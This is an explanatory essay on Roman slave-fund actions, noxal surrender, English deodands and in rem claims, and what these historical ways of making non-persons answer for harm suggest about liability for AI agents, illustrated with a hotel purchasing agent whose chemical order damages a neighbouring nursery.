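# Peculium, Ships and Deodands: Historical Ways of Making Non-Persons Answer for Harm, and Their Use for AI Agents

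## What does it mean for something that is not a person to answer for harm?

Liability is the legal duty to pay for a debt or for harm. Courts normally place it on a person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company. But Roman slaves ran businesses, animals and carts injured people, and ships collided, though the law counted none of them as full persons. Roman, English and maritime law each found ways to take payment from a source connected to the event: a fund that the slave managed, the slave or animal that did the harm, the object that had killed someone, or the ship. Lawyers and computer scientists now propose similar devices for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act with little supervision. Such a device may give victims an extra source of payment or let owners avoid paying. Judging which it does requires a few concepts from ordinary private law.

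### Persons, things and claims

A legal person is a human being or an organisation that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) trace the sharp division between persons, who hold rights and duties, and objects, which hold neither, to ancient Rome and the early common law. The law creates a company's personhood but only recognises a human being's. AI systems are objects wherever the law has ruled on their status.

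According to *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000), creditors want a company to have somebody with authority to commit it to contracts and a pool of assets from which they can collect. People have both too, and everything they own backs their promises. A company's pool, however, is separate from what its owners and managers own. Setting assets apart so that certain creditors can reach them and others cannot is called asset partitioning.

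Company law separates a company's assets from its shareholders' assets in two ways. It gives the company's creditors first claim on the company's assets, ahead of the shareholders' personal creditors. It also bars the company's creditors from the shareholders' own property, which is called limited liability. A legal system can have the first rule without the second. In a general partnership, the firm's creditors have first claim on the firm's assets and can still pursue the partners personally for the rest. A fund for a slave or an AI agent could follow the company model or the partnership model, and the choice largely determines how much a victim recovers.

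Lawyers also distinguish claims by their target. An action in personam is a claim against a person, payable out of everything that person owns. An action in rem is a claim against a thing, such as a ship, payable out of that thing or the security given for it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Freeman v. Alderson* (1886). Two claimants had sued Henry Alderson, who lived outside Texas, for half of a tract of land there. They gave notice only by publication, and Alderson never appeared. They won their half, and the sheriff then sold Alderson's remaining half to cover $61.45 in court costs. The Supreme Court refused to recognise that sale. The Texas court had power over the disputed land and could divide it, but it had no power over Alderson himself, so it could not impose a debt on him collectible from his other property. Where a court controls only a thing, the creditor can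 recover no more than the thing is worth and needs a separate claim against the owner for the rest.

Judges have disagreed about whether the thing itself bears any blame. Justice Field, writing in the Alderson case, described actions in rem as proceedings against property "treated as responsible" for the claim. Holmes (1900), writing for the Massachusetts court in *William B. Tyler vs. Judges of the Court of Registration*, rejected that idea. "All proceedings, like all rights, are really against persons," he wrote, and a ship that "commits" a wrong is shorthand for some man who did. On his account, naming the thing as defendant is a convenient way to show that the suit reaches only the property and creates no unlimited personal debt. The U.S. Supreme Court's earlier decision in *Steamboat Burns* (1869) fits his view, because it shows that a boat could be a defendant without being a person.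 State law allowed suits against such boats by name, but the Court would not hear an appeal in a steamboat's name because only a human being or an organised body of people could bring one.

### Creditors who chose, and creditors who did not

A debt can arise from contract, where both sides agreed to deal, or from tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, which makes people pay for harm to others with whom they may have no agreement. A supplier who ships goods on credit is a voluntary creditor, while a pedestrian hit by the buyer's van is an involuntary creditor, someone who has a claim because they suffered harm but never chose to deal with the debtor. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) uses "involuntary creditor" for tort victims generally.

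A supplier can inspect a buyer's accounts, ask for a deposit, charge more or refuse to deal. The two can also agree to limit liability. Hansmann and Kraakman recount that English manufacturing companies could not obtain limited liability from the state before 1855, yet by 1844 there were nearly a thousand joint stock companies, some with thousands of members. Many wrote limited liability into their contracts, and the courts came to enforce those clauses against creditors who had signed them. Such a clause could not bind a passer-by, so only a general rule of law can limit what a stranger recovers. Hansmann and Kraakman think such a rule is hard to defend, because it lets a business choose its legal form in order to leave accident costs with the victims.

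On the other side, an overview on FindLaw points out that lenders who restrain a risky firm may also protect tort victims, and that unlimited liability may deter little if scattered shareholders cannot monitor the firm. But a lender cares about accidents only as far as they threaten the loan. The pedestrian still faces a judgment-proof debtor, one with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so liability deters it too little.

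### A purchasing agent and a leaking drum

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent picks a place, compares hotels within the budget, books the flights and perhaps negotiates with a hotel's own agent over the room.

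The developer is whoever builds or trains the AI model or agent, and the deployer is whoever uses the agent for their own purposes. Several firms may share the developer's role, with one training the underlying model, another adapting it to a task and a third building the surrounding software.

Suppose a hotel deploys a purchasing agent and gives it an account holding £20,000. The agent finds cheap pool chemicals and books delivery for a day when the storeroom is shut. The driver leaves the drums by the fence, where they leak and destroy £200,000 worth of plants at the nursery next door. Many people would say the agent should be accountable, which could mean any of three things.

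They could mean that the nursery should be able to name the agent as defendant, as it might name a steamboat. The nursery could then address its court papers to the agent, but that alone would not get the nursery any money.

They could mean that the agent should be the source of payment. If the £20,000 in the account goes to the nursery, the agent has "paid" in a sense, though the hotel supplied the money. The nursery bears the other £180,000 of loss unless somebody else owes it.

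Or they could mean that the threat of payment should change how the agent behaves. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument that AI systems with property have something to lose, so sanctions can deter them as they deter companies and humans. Whether a falling balance would change this agent's choices depends on how its developer trained it, and legal title to the account does not settle that. The behaviour of the people around the agent is easier to predict. A hotel that can lose at most £20,000 has little financial reason to guard against a £200,000 accident. The developer loses nothing, even though it could have added a check on delivery dates.

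The three roles can even fall to three different parties. For example, the nursery sues the hotel, the developer's insurer pays because the developer had promised to cover the hotel for such losses, and the developer adds the delivery check to keep its insurance. So a proposal to make AI agents "accountable" is incomplete if it leaves out who fills each role.

### Is there an accountability gap?

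Much of the case for new legal devices rests on the claim that, under present law, nobody answers for some of the harm AI systems cause. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, define an accountability gap as a missing link between a law and a responsible decision or action. They expect such gaps in three settings: where a system decides for itself, where a human and a machine produce a decision that nobody can divide between them, and where many systems learn from and coordinate with one another. The Law Commission uses the narrower term "liability gaps" for cases where no natural or legal person is liable for what an AI system did.

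The Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant after its makers had tested it thoroughly and followed every standard. The makers might argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury. The Commission suggests this would probably fail, since English negligence law does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism, and a robot that moves around an infant might obviously hurt one. Their better defence is that they took all reasonable precautions and so breached no duty. The infant would then have no negligence claim. The Commission adds that this may be acceptable, because the law already leaves plenty of harm by humans and companies uncompensated. Anyone objecting to a particular gap needs to show that it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

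Others doubt that there is much of a gap. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by a senior English judge, published a legal statement on non-deliberate harm, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises its conclusion as being that English law can largely deal with such harm without a special regime. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a developer or deployer could be liable even where the AI acted autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that in practice there is always a user who decided to deploy the system. He accepted that causation may be hard to prove but thought that gap more theoretical than real, since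 courts have dealt with difficult proof before, as in claims over asbestos-related cancer.

The point about the user is harder to apply in a case that Leibo and colleagues consider, where an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), published some months after the taskforce's statement, still finds a "legal attribution gap", but places it in the technical infrastructure, which does not give an agent's outputs a clear legal context. It treats strict liability for deployers (liability without proof of fault) as an open question.

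These writers are partly addressing different problems, because the nursery can go unpaid for several reasons. The hotel may have taken reasonable care, which leaves the nursery no claim in negligence. The nursery may be unable to find out whose agent placed the order. Or the hotel may be clearly liable but bankrupt. Lavy gives a good answer to the charge that legal principle has no place for AI, but it doesn't help a creditor of a bankrupt hotel. A register of agents would help the nursery find the hotel, and a protected fund would help it collect. Neither would change what counts as negligence. That would take a new rule of liability, which a legislature could pass with or without the fund.

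### Four questions for every device

The historical devices differ a good deal in form, and so do the modern proposals. Four questions make them comparable.

1. **What triggers it?** The trigger may be an unpaid debt, an injury or a death, and the claimant may or may not have to prove that somebody was at fault.
2. **Which assets pay?** Payment may come from a fund, from the thing that did the harm, from an insurer or from everything the owner has.
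3. **Who receives the money?** The victim does not always get it. The deodand, an object or animal that had caused a death, was forfeit to the English Crown. Where several creditors share a fund, their order matters too. If the hotel's agent also owes a supplier £5,000, a rule that puts the supplier first leaves the nursery £15,000 of the £20,000, while a rule that divides the account in proportion to the claims leaves it about £19,500.
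4. **What is left of the owner's own liability?** For an AI agent this needs asking twice, because the hotel may own the account while the developer owns the model. A device can release one of them and leave the other exposed.

The fourth answer sorts the devices into two groups. In additional liability, a fund or thing is liable and the owner remains liable too. In substitute liability, the liability of the fund or thing replaces all or part of the owner's. Suppose a new statute makes the agent's account pay for harm without proof of fault, and the hotel is solvent. The nursery, which lost £200,000, would then recover the following sums.

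| Rule | If the hotel was careless | If the hotel took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim only | £200,000 from the hotel | Nothing |
| Account as additional liability | £20,000 from the account and £180,000 from the hotel | £20,000 from the account |
| Account as substitute liability | £20,000 from the account | £20,000 from the account |

Substitution does not always leave the victim worse off than having no device. If the hotel was careful, even a substitute fund pays the nursery £20,000 that negligence law would have refused, but if the hotel was careless, the nursery gets £180,000 less than negligence law would have awarded. We therefore need to know what the owner would have owed without the fund before we can say what the fund replaces. The same is true of Rome. Leibo and colleagues describe the peculium, the fund that a Roman master let a slave manage, as a cap on the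 master's liability, and a cap takes something from creditors only if the master would otherwise have owed more.

An additional fund is most useful when the hotel is insolvent, but only if the hotel's bank and other lenders cannot take the money first. Protecting the fund from the hotel's creditors is the first half of asset partitioning, and it does not require limited liability. Some advocates, however, want limited liability for its own sake. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* reports that one of the reasons the Law Commission lists for giving AI systems legal personality is that it would separate developers from liability and so might encourage innovation. If a developer would otherwise have been liable, this is substitute liability, and the developer keeps money that its victims could have recovered.

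## How did Roman law make a slave's business answer for its debts?

The agents in this part of Roman law were enslaved human beings, and the jurists who developed it were mostly concerned with what masters and creditors owed one another. They priced slaves as they priced oxen, and when one slave's fund included another slave, the jurist Marcian counted the second slave's death as a reduction in the fund. Lawyers still study the rules because slaves ran Roman shops, farms and ships and made contracts every day, yet could not own anything or be sued.

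Two texts preserve most of the detail. *The Four Commentaries of Gaius on the Institutes of the Civil Law* (translated by Scott, 1932) is a second-century textbook. The Digest is a collection of extracts from earlier jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century. Its book 15 covers the slave's fund (*The Digest or Pandects, Book XV*, Scott, 1932), and book 14, which Scott also translated, covers ships, managers and trading stock.

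### Why masters at first owed nothing

From the second century BC, Roman conquests sharply increased the number of slaves, and heads of households left more of their business to them. Heine and Quintavalla explain that the old civil law was poorly suited to this because a contract bound only the people who made it. The master had not made the contract, and the slave who had made it could not be taken to court because he had no legal personality. Ulpian, the jurist whose commentary fills much of Scott's book 15, wrote, "A slave cannot owe anything." When people spoke of a slave's debts, they were describing a fact rather than a legal obligation.

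The master still got the benefits. If a slave bought wine on credit and resold it, the master was entitled to the customers' money, but the merchant who had supplied the wine had no claim against anyone. Outsiders grew reluctant to deal with slaves on those terms.

The praetor, the magistrate in charge of litigation, closed the gap by creating new actions. He published an edict listing the claims he would allow, and he sent each case to a judge with written instructions called a formula. Gaius shows that a formula could set the award at a fixed sum, leave it open, or limit it to "not more than" a stated sum. The praetor let the creditor sue the master on the slave's contract, sometimes for the whole debt and sometimes only up to a limit, without giving the slave legal personality.

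| Action | When it applied | Most the master could owe | What the creditor had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quod iussu* (on an authorisation) | The master authorised the contract | The whole debt | The authorisation, and a contract within its terms |
| *Institoria* (on a manager) | The master put the slave in charge of a shop or other business | The whole debt | The appointment, and a debt belonging to that business |
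| *Exercitoria* (on a ship's operator) | The operator put someone in charge of a ship | The whole debt | The appointment, and a contract for the ship's purposes |
| *De peculio* (on the fund) | The slave made a contract, with or without the master's knowledge | The value of the fund, less what the slave owed the master | The debt, and something left in the fund |
| *De in rem verso* (on a benefit to the master) | The slave used what he received for the master's affairs | The value of the benefit | That the money or goods went into the master's affairs |
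| *Tributoria* (on sharing out) | The slave traded with the fund, and the master knew and did not object | The creditor's proportional share of the trading stock | The master's knowledge, and that he knowingly shared out too little |

### When the master owed the whole debt

The simplest case was a contract that the master had authorised. Someone who deals with a slave on the master's word "gives credit to the father or master", as Gaius puts it in de Zulueta's translation, reprinted by the Ames Foundation. Such a creditor relied on the master's whole property, so the praetor let him claim against all of it. The master could give his word in person, by letter or through a messenger, for one contract or for many. Ulpian's example of a general authorisation is a master who invites someone to do any business he likes with the slave Stichus "at my risk". Signing the slave's contract, or approving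 it afterwards, had the same effect. A master could withdraw his authorisation, but only before the debt arose. Its terms also limited what he owed, so a master who had authorised a loan at six per cent did not owe a higher rate that the slave had agreed to.

Under the *actio institoria*, a master who put a slave in charge of a shop, a farm or a money-lender's table was liable in full on every contract that belonged to the job, even if he had not approved it individually. If he had appointed the slave only to sell goods, buyers could use this action against him, but someone who sold goods to the slave could not.

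A master could escape the *actio institoria* by putting up a notice that forbade business with the slave. In Scott's book 14, Ulpian sets strict conditions. The notice had to hang in front of the shop, in plain letters readable from the ground, and in Greek or Latin according to the place. A customer could not excuse himself by saying he could not read. But the master was liable if rain destroyed the notice or somebody took it down, even if the slave had removed it to cheat the customer, unless the customer had taken part in the fraud. So the master bore the risk that the slave would hide the limits on the slave's authority.

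The *actio exercitoria* gave customers stronger protection. It let them sue the operator of a ship, meaning whoever took its receipts, whether he owned it or leased it. Ulpian's reason was that a customer can usually look into a shop manager's standing but often has no time to look into a shipmaster's when dealing with him in port. Shipmasters sometimes appointed substitutes, and a substitute's contracts bound the operator even if the operator had forbidden the appointment.

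Lenders still had to take some care. Africanus discusses a lender who advanced money to repair a ship. The lender had to show that the ship needed repairs and that the loan was not much larger than the repairs required. He did not have to show that the shipmaster spent the money on them. But he might lose his claim if he lent money for a sail on an island where nobody sold sails.

When the shipmaster was a free man, the creditor could sue him on the contract even without the edict on ships. The edict gave the creditor a second possible defendant, the ship's operator. Paul says that "no action is transferred by this edict, but one is added". The creditor still had to choose between the two, because suing either one ended his claim against the other.

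### When the master owed only up to a limit

Many masters had neither authorised a contract nor appointed the slave to anything, and what they owed then depended on what they knew. Paul and Ulpian set out three levels of liability for the master of a slave who operated a ship on his own account. If the master consented, he owed the whole debt. If he only knew about it, he had to share the trading stock with the creditors. If he knew nothing, he owed no more than the slave's fund could cover.

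That fund, the peculium, legally remained the master's property. It could include money, goods, land, debts that outsiders owed, and other slaves with their own funds. Masters used it as an incentive as well as working capital. According to Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2014), in *Incomplete Organizations*, they sometimes promised a slave his freedom if he increased the fund by a set amount.

The *actio de peculio* covered nearly any contract the slave made. The main exception was a guarantee of somebody else's debt, given as a favour and unconnected to the *peculium* or the master's business. The master was liable even if he had forbidden the business: a shop notice reading "I forbid any business to be transacted with my slave Januarius" protected him from the *actio institoria* but not from the *actio de peculio*. The creditor sued the master, so the action was in personam, but the master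 owed no more than the value of the *peculium*.

### What was the fund worth?

The rules of valuation favoured the master at most points. He had to hand property over to the slave to add it to the fund, unless the slave already held it, but he could take it back just by changing his mind. Atanasov (2020), in *The Role of Master's Will and Causa Peculiaris*, thinks the jurists required a real transfer so that masters could not deceive creditors by setting property apart in name only. He gives the same explanation for the rule that the fund did not grow when a master recorded a debt to the slave that he did not owe.

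The judge then deducted whatever the slave owed the master, including loans, the value of things the slave had stolen from him, and sums the master had already paid to the slave's creditors. He also deducted the slave's debts to the master's other dependants and to anyone under the master's guardianship. These deductions put the master ahead of every outside creditor. Ulpian justified this by saying that the master "is presumed to have been more diligent", like a creditor who sues before the others. The presumption was a fiction, since Gaius says that a master could have no legal claim against his own slave.

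Among outside creditors, the first to obtain judgment had priority, even if another had sued earlier. Only a few claims, such as those of a child whose property the slave had managed as guardian, came ahead of the rest. The judge valued the fund as it stood at judgment, so a creditor could sue while the fund was empty and win if money arrived before judgment. If he recovered only part of the debt, he could sue again when the fund grew, but he could not demand security for that future growth.

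The most obvious danger to creditors was that the master could withdraw assets from the fund, so the praetor took the master's motive into account. If the master had reduced the fund in bad faith, the judge counted the missing assets as if they were still there. Paying another genuine creditor was not bad faith, but moving assets elsewhere because he expected a suit was, and so was letting the slave entangle the fund's affairs in a way that harmed the creditors.

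The remedy had gaps. A master who had paid the missing amount to one creditor did not owe it again to the next. If the slave owed the master as much as the master had removed, the master owed nothing for the fraud. If he had withdrawn assets in good faith, creditors could claim only against what remained.

As long as the slave lived and had the same master, the creditor could sue at any time. If the slave died, or the master freed or sold him, the creditor had one year to sue that master. After a sale, the creditor could also sue the buyer, who now controlled the slave and any new fund.

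### Money spent on the master's affairs

A creditor who found the fund empty could still recover through the *actio de in rem verso* if the master had benefited from the slave's transaction. Gaius gives the example of a slave who borrows ten sesterces, pays five to his master's creditor and spends the other five some other way. The master owes the first five even if the fund is empty, because the payment cleared his own debt. He owes the other five only up to the amount in the fund. One formula covered both questions, and the judge considered the master's benefit before turning to the fund.

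The jurists cared more about whether the slave had spent the money on the master's affairs than about how things turned out. If the slave bought grain for the household and it burned in the master's granary, the master still owed the price. If the slave decorated the house with stucco that the master had not ordered, the master did not have to pay for it, though the creditor could remove the stucco if that did not damage the house. A creditor who lent money because the slave falsely said it was for the master had no claim of this kind, since he should have checked. Claims of this kind had no time limit.

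One case from the first century BC shows how little it might yield. A master leased land to his slave and gave him oxen. The oxen proved unsuitable, so the master told him to sell them and buy others with the proceeds. The slave sold the first team, bought a second on credit and went bankrupt without paying. The second team's seller sued the master, who now had the animals.

The jurist answered that the fund included only what remained after deducting the slave's debts to the master. The master had benefited from the new oxen, but he had already contributed the price of the old ones, so he owed only the difference. The text gives no prices, but if the old team sold for 600 and the new one cost 800, the seller would recover 200 and the master would keep the oxen.

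Aubert (2009), in *Productive Investments in Agriculture*, notes that even this claim required the seller to find out about the earlier sale and its price. Valuing the fund was harder still, since it took an audit of both the master's and the slave's accounts. The full-liability actions did not fit the facts, because the master had given his order to the slave, not the seller, and a slave who farmed as a tenant was not an appointed manager.

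### Sharing the trading stock

A master who knew that his slave was trading with the fund, and did not object, lost his right to be paid first. Under the *actio tributoria* he had to share the trading stock with the outside creditors in proportion to what each was owed. The stock included goods, the money from selling them, the shop's tools and any slaves bought with the takings, but not the rest of the fund. The master normally made the division himself, and a creditor sued only if the master had knowingly given out too little. For any one debt, the creditor had to choose between this action and the *actio de peculio*.

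Suppose a slave's fund is worth 10,000 sesterces, all of it trading stock. The slave owes his master 4,000, a potter 5,000 and a wine merchant 5,000.

Under the *actio de peculio*, the judge first deducts the 4,000 the slave owes his master, which leaves 6,000. The potter wins judgment first and gets his 5,000. Once the master pays him, the slave owes the master another 5,000, which the judge in the next case also deducts. The wine merchant gets the remaining 1,000.

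Under the *actio tributoria*, there is 10,000 to meet claims of 14,000, so everyone receives five-sevenths of what he is owed. In a smaller example from Julian, the stock was worth 30 gold coins, the master had lent 15, and two other creditors had lent 30 between them. The master should have kept only 10 of the 15 he was owed and given 10 to each of the others.

If the master had appointed the slave to run the business, both suppliers could recover in full under the *actio institoria*. The last column shows how much of the fund would remain to repay the master's own loan.

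| Action | Potter | Wine merchant | Left for the master's loan of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *De peculio* | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| *Tributoria* | 3,571 | 3,571 | 2,857 |
| *Institoria* | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The potter does better with the *actio de peculio* if he is confident of winning his case first. The wine merchant gains much from equal sharing, mostly at the potter's expense. But equal sharing applies only to the stock. If most of the 10,000 were in land and the stock were worth less than 2,800, even the wine merchant would do better to take his 1,000 from the fund. For this reason, Gaius thought the *actio de peculio* was usually the better choice.

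Under the *actio institoria*, the size of the fund made no difference to the suppliers. If the stock burned, they could still collect 10,000 from the master's other property. Gaius remarked that nobody who could certainly recover the whole debt this way would be foolish enough to take the trouble of proving what was in a fund. A creditor who did so by mistake could lose out, because someone who sued on the fund when he could have sued on an authorisation generally lost the better claim.

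### Was this early limited liability?

Limiting what the owner of a business can lose makes the business look much like a modern company. Atanasov compares the master to the sole owner of a limited company, who puts in the initial capital, can add more later, and can be the company's creditor or debtor. Hansmann and colleagues also see something close to limited liability. Citing earlier work by Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti, they write that a master who took no active part in the management owed at most the value of the fund plus whatever he had received from it. Ulpian's rule was slightly more favorable to masters, since taking the fund back did not in itself count as a benefit from the business.

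Hansmann and colleagues nevertheless deny that the slave's business was a legal entity, because its creditors had no first claim on its assets. If the master in the example went bankrupt, his personal creditors could reach the 10,000 of stock too. In *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (2006), the same three scholars call protection against an owner's personal creditors "entity shielding" and rank it above limited liability in economic and historical importance. Of these two parts of asset partitioning, Roman slave-run businesses had limited liability but not entity shielding.

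The rules on trading stock gave a slave's business limited protection from outside creditors. If a slave ran two shops, Ulpian thought the creditors of each should share only in that shop's goods, so that one group did not get paid out of the other's property. But his rule did not stop the master's own creditors from claiming the goods of either shop.

The comparison with a company also fails when the master appointed the manager. He was then liable for all of the manager's business debts, whereas a shareholder can help choose the people who run a company and still keep limited liability. Heine and Quintavalla object on similar grounds to treating the fund as the high point of Roman law, since it was one of several remedies that praetors introduced over time. The term "limited liability" fits a passive master fairly well but describes slave-run business as a whole poorly.

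Historians also disagree about which actions came first. Gaius starts with authorisation, followed by ships, managers, the fund and benefits to the master, but the praetor's edict, as the Digest preserves it, puts authorisation last. Neither list need be chronological, since an author might put full liability first because it is the simplest case. The jurists who discussed the dispute over the oxen mention only the two limited actions, but Aubert rejects the inference that the others did not yet exist. He holds that the actions on authorisations and managers already existed by then and did not apply to a slave tenant.

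The fund added to the master's liability rather than replacing it, because under the old civil law he had owed nothing. This holds whether the fund or full liability came first. If full liability came first, the praetor added the fund to cover contracts that no master had authorised. If the fund came first, it limited liability to its value, and the later actions removed that limit for masters who had authorised the business. Leibo and colleagues call the peculium a cap on the master's liability, which is right only for contracts he had no part in. A master who had authorised the business was liable without limit, however small the fund.

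A son in his father's power could also have a fund of this kind. According to Ulpian, a person who contracted with a son had two debtors, the son for the whole amount and the father up to the value of the fund. If the father took the fund away, the creditor could still sue the son, whereas a slave's creditor could sue only the master.

The six actions mostly helped voluntary creditors. Someone whom the slave had robbed or injured relied mainly on separate actions for wrongs. In the hotel purchasing agent's case, rules like these would have helped the firm that sold the pool chemicals on credit, but not the nursery whose plants the chemicals destroyed.

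## Why did the law take the slave, animal or object that did the harm?

A neighbour whose wall a slave had knocked down could not use the actions on the slave's contracts. For theft, damage and insult, the Romans had an older device called noxal surrender, which let an owner hand over the slave or animal that did the wrong instead of paying for the harm. English law later confiscated carts, horses and boats that had killed people, but the proceeds went to the Crown.

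Most of the surviving rules deal with how much the owner should lose and what he had known, so a belief that the slave, ox or cart was guilty explains them only in part. Holmes thought that such rules, along with suits against ships, began as revenge on the offending thing.

### Paying or handing over the slave

When a slave, or a child still in his father's power, stole or caused damage, the victim sued the master or father. According to Gaius's *Fourth Commentary*, in the Latin Library, a defendant who lost could choose to pay the damages or surrender the offender to the victim. Gaius thought it unjust that a slave's misconduct should cost the master more than the slave was worth. He did not discuss what a surrendered slave might suffer at the victim's hands.

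A master could hand over the slave instead of paying damages, which capped his loss at the slave's value. If the slave was worth 2,000 sesterces, the master could surrender the slave when the court awarded more than that, and pay the damages when it awarded less. A victim who received the slave could sell the slave for 2,000 sesterces.

| Damages | Master's cheaper course | Master's loss | Victim's shortfall |
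|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Pay | 1,500 | 0 |
| 2,500 | Surrender the slave | 2,000 | 500 |
| 5,000 | Surrender the slave | 2,000 | 3,000 |

A victim could receive less than the award and still recover his full loss. Thieves owed at least double the value of what they took, so a victim who had lost goods worth 1,500 could claim 3,000. If he received the slave instead, he still got more than he had lost. For ordinary damage, the margin between the award and the loss was smaller.

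The ceiling on the master's liability left victims worse off when the slave had injured several people. Ulpian writes in Book 9 of the Digest, translated in Scott's *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), that the first victim to win judgment had priority, as with claims on a slave's fund. Once the master surrendered the slave to that victim, later winners could not enforce their judgments. If two victims had claims of 3,000 each and the slave was worth 2,000, one would receive the slave and the other would receive nothing. But a master who paid the first victim kept the slave and remained liable for the next claim, so over the years a troublesome slave could cost him more than the slave was worth.

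The ceiling's history helps explain it. According to Buckland's *The Slave as Man* (2010), an online reissue of a 1908 chapter, the system began in private vengeance. At first the two sides could agree on a money payment, and later the victim was entitled to one unless the master surrendered the slave. If so, the master was paying to keep the slave, and few masters would pay more than the slave was worth to them. Gaius's rule that a master could escape liability by surrendering a dead slave's body supports this account. A corpse is useless as compensation, but handing it over makes sense if the victim's original right was to the wrongdoer himself.

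### Liability that moved with the wrongdoer

Noxal liability followed the slave. If the master sold him after the wrong, the victim sued the buyer. If the master freed him, the victim sued the former slave directly, and surrender was no longer an option. If a free man did wrong and then became a slave, his new master became liable. Jurists disagreed about what happened when the victim acquired the slave, since nobody could sue himself. One school thought the claim ended, while the other thought it revived once the victim parted with the slave.

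Because the victim sued whoever controlled the slave, an owner had a reason to lose control of him. The praetor guarded against this by giving the victim two options if a defendant denied having the slave. The victim could make the defendant swear that he did not have the slave and had not fraudulently got rid of him, or could sue for full damages, with no option of surrender, and try to prove the denial false. An owner who had told his slave to run away was liable for full damages in such a suit. But if the slave had escaped on his own, the owner owed nothing while the slave was gone.

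### When the master had known

A master also lost the option of surrendering the slave if he had known about the wrong and could have stopped it. He then owed full damages, as though he had done the harm himself. Paul restricted this rule to masters who were able to intervene. In his example, a master who sees his slave injure somebody on the far bank of a river, and cannot prevent it, may still surrender the slave.

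The master's full liability arose from his own conduct, so he remained liable even if he sold or freed the slave, or if the slave died. His heir did not inherit the liability. Jurists disagreed about whether the slave's wrong still counted separately. Celsus thought that the *lex Aquilia*, the main statute on wrongful damage, excused a slave who obeyed his master, since he could have been killed for disobeying. Julian thought the victim could sue over either the master's conduct or the slave's wrong, and Ulpian agreed. According to Paul, the victim could collect only one penalty.

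Paul explained how surrender and full liability worked together when a slave had two owners. Suppose two men own the slave worth 2,000, only one of them knew of the wrong, and the damages are 5,000. The victim sues the other owner, who surrenders the slave. Paul thought it unjust for this to release the owner who knew as well, when the slave was worth so little. The victim could therefore also sue the owner who knew, for the damages less the slave's value, and recover the remaining 3,000.

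Noxal surrender limited what an innocent owner could lose but left a culpable owner fully liable. If an innocent owner would otherwise have owed nothing, the rule gave the victim a slave or a payment. But modern employers usually owe full damages for harm that employees negligently cause at work, so letting them dismiss the employee instead of paying would take money from victims. Surrender also deprived a master of something he had to pay to replace, which is less true of a firm that deletes one copy of an AI model.

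### Animals that acted out of character

The Twelve Tables, Rome's code of the fifth century BC, gave the owner of a four-footed animal the same choice between payment and surrender. Ulpian wrote that an animal cannot commit a legal wrong because it lacks reason (Scott's translation), so he did not justify the rule by the animal's guilt.

The action applied when a domestic animal did harm contrary to its nature, such as a horse that kicked someone who was patting it. If a mule threw its load because the driver had overloaded it, the victim had to sue for wrongful damage instead. If someone struck a horse and it kicked a bystander, whoever struck it was liable. The action thus covered harm that was no human's fault. It did not cover harm by an escaped bear, because a wild animal's owner lost ownership when it got away. A free man injured by an animal could recover his medical costs and lost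 work, but nothing for scars, since the jurists held that a free person's body had no price.

As with slaves, liability passed to the animal's new owner. It ended if the animal died before the parties formally joined issue. If a third party killed the animal after that point, the owner had to pay the damages in full or hand over his claim against the killer. An owner who falsely denied in court that the animal was his also owed the full amount.

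### How a thing became a deodand

In medieval England, an official called the coroner summoned a local jury to inquire into a sudden death. The jury could find that an animal or object had caused the death and set a value on the thing responsible. The owner then forfeited it to the Crown as a deodand, a term from the Latin for something to be given to God. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* finds the first official mention of deodands in a text of 1275–76, which drew on an existing practice and did not define the term. Owners often paid the jury's valuation and kept the thing, but historians disagree about whether they had a right to do so.

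The lawyers' test was whether the thing had "moved to the death". Lord Campbell, a judge and politician who wanted to abolish deodands, gave the House of Lords examples in February 1845, recorded in the parliamentary record Hansard. If a man fell while climbing the wheel of a stationary waggon, only the wheel was a deodand. If the waggon was moving, the owner forfeited the waggon, the horses and the load. A ship was a deodand if someone fell from it in fresh water but not in salt water. A house door that fell on someone was exempt because it was part of the land. Owners lost their property even if they were innocent. For example, if a stranger took a man's sword without permission and killed someone with it, the owner forfeited the sword.

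Juries often departed from these rules. In 1272 a Bedford man named William le Cupere climbed into a church belfry to look for pigeons, fell through an opening and died. The jury chose the ladder he had climbed, though it had played no part in the fall, and valued it at sixpence. In 1336 a London jury blamed a seaman's fall from a mast on his drunkenness and a rope. They valued the rope at ten shillings and said that nothing else on the ship had been moving, which spared the ship.

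Juries often set deodands at low values. Smith, a historian whom Kirton-Darling cites, suggests that they disliked fining otherwise responsible neighbours and attaching the stigma of a large deodand to them. A writer in 1845 claimed that jurors had always kept the amounts moderate out of respect for property and for the owner's innocence. England's first recorded railway deodand, in 1833, was also low. A train of three waggons had killed a girl named Jane Hazell, and the jury charged £2 on a single waggon and its sand.

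The money went to the Crown, or to a lord or town to which the Crown had granted it. The victim's family had no right to it, though some families received it as a favour. In 1825, two London widows received £50 for a coach and horses and £10 for a cask of ginger. In 1837, the Treasury agreed to give a failed parachute to a fund for the widow of the stuntman Robert Cocking, though she never collected it. In at least one case, a jury used the threat of a deodand as leverage, which apparently got a shipowner named Mellish to support John Skinner's widow in 1833.

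### Religion, revenue or blame?

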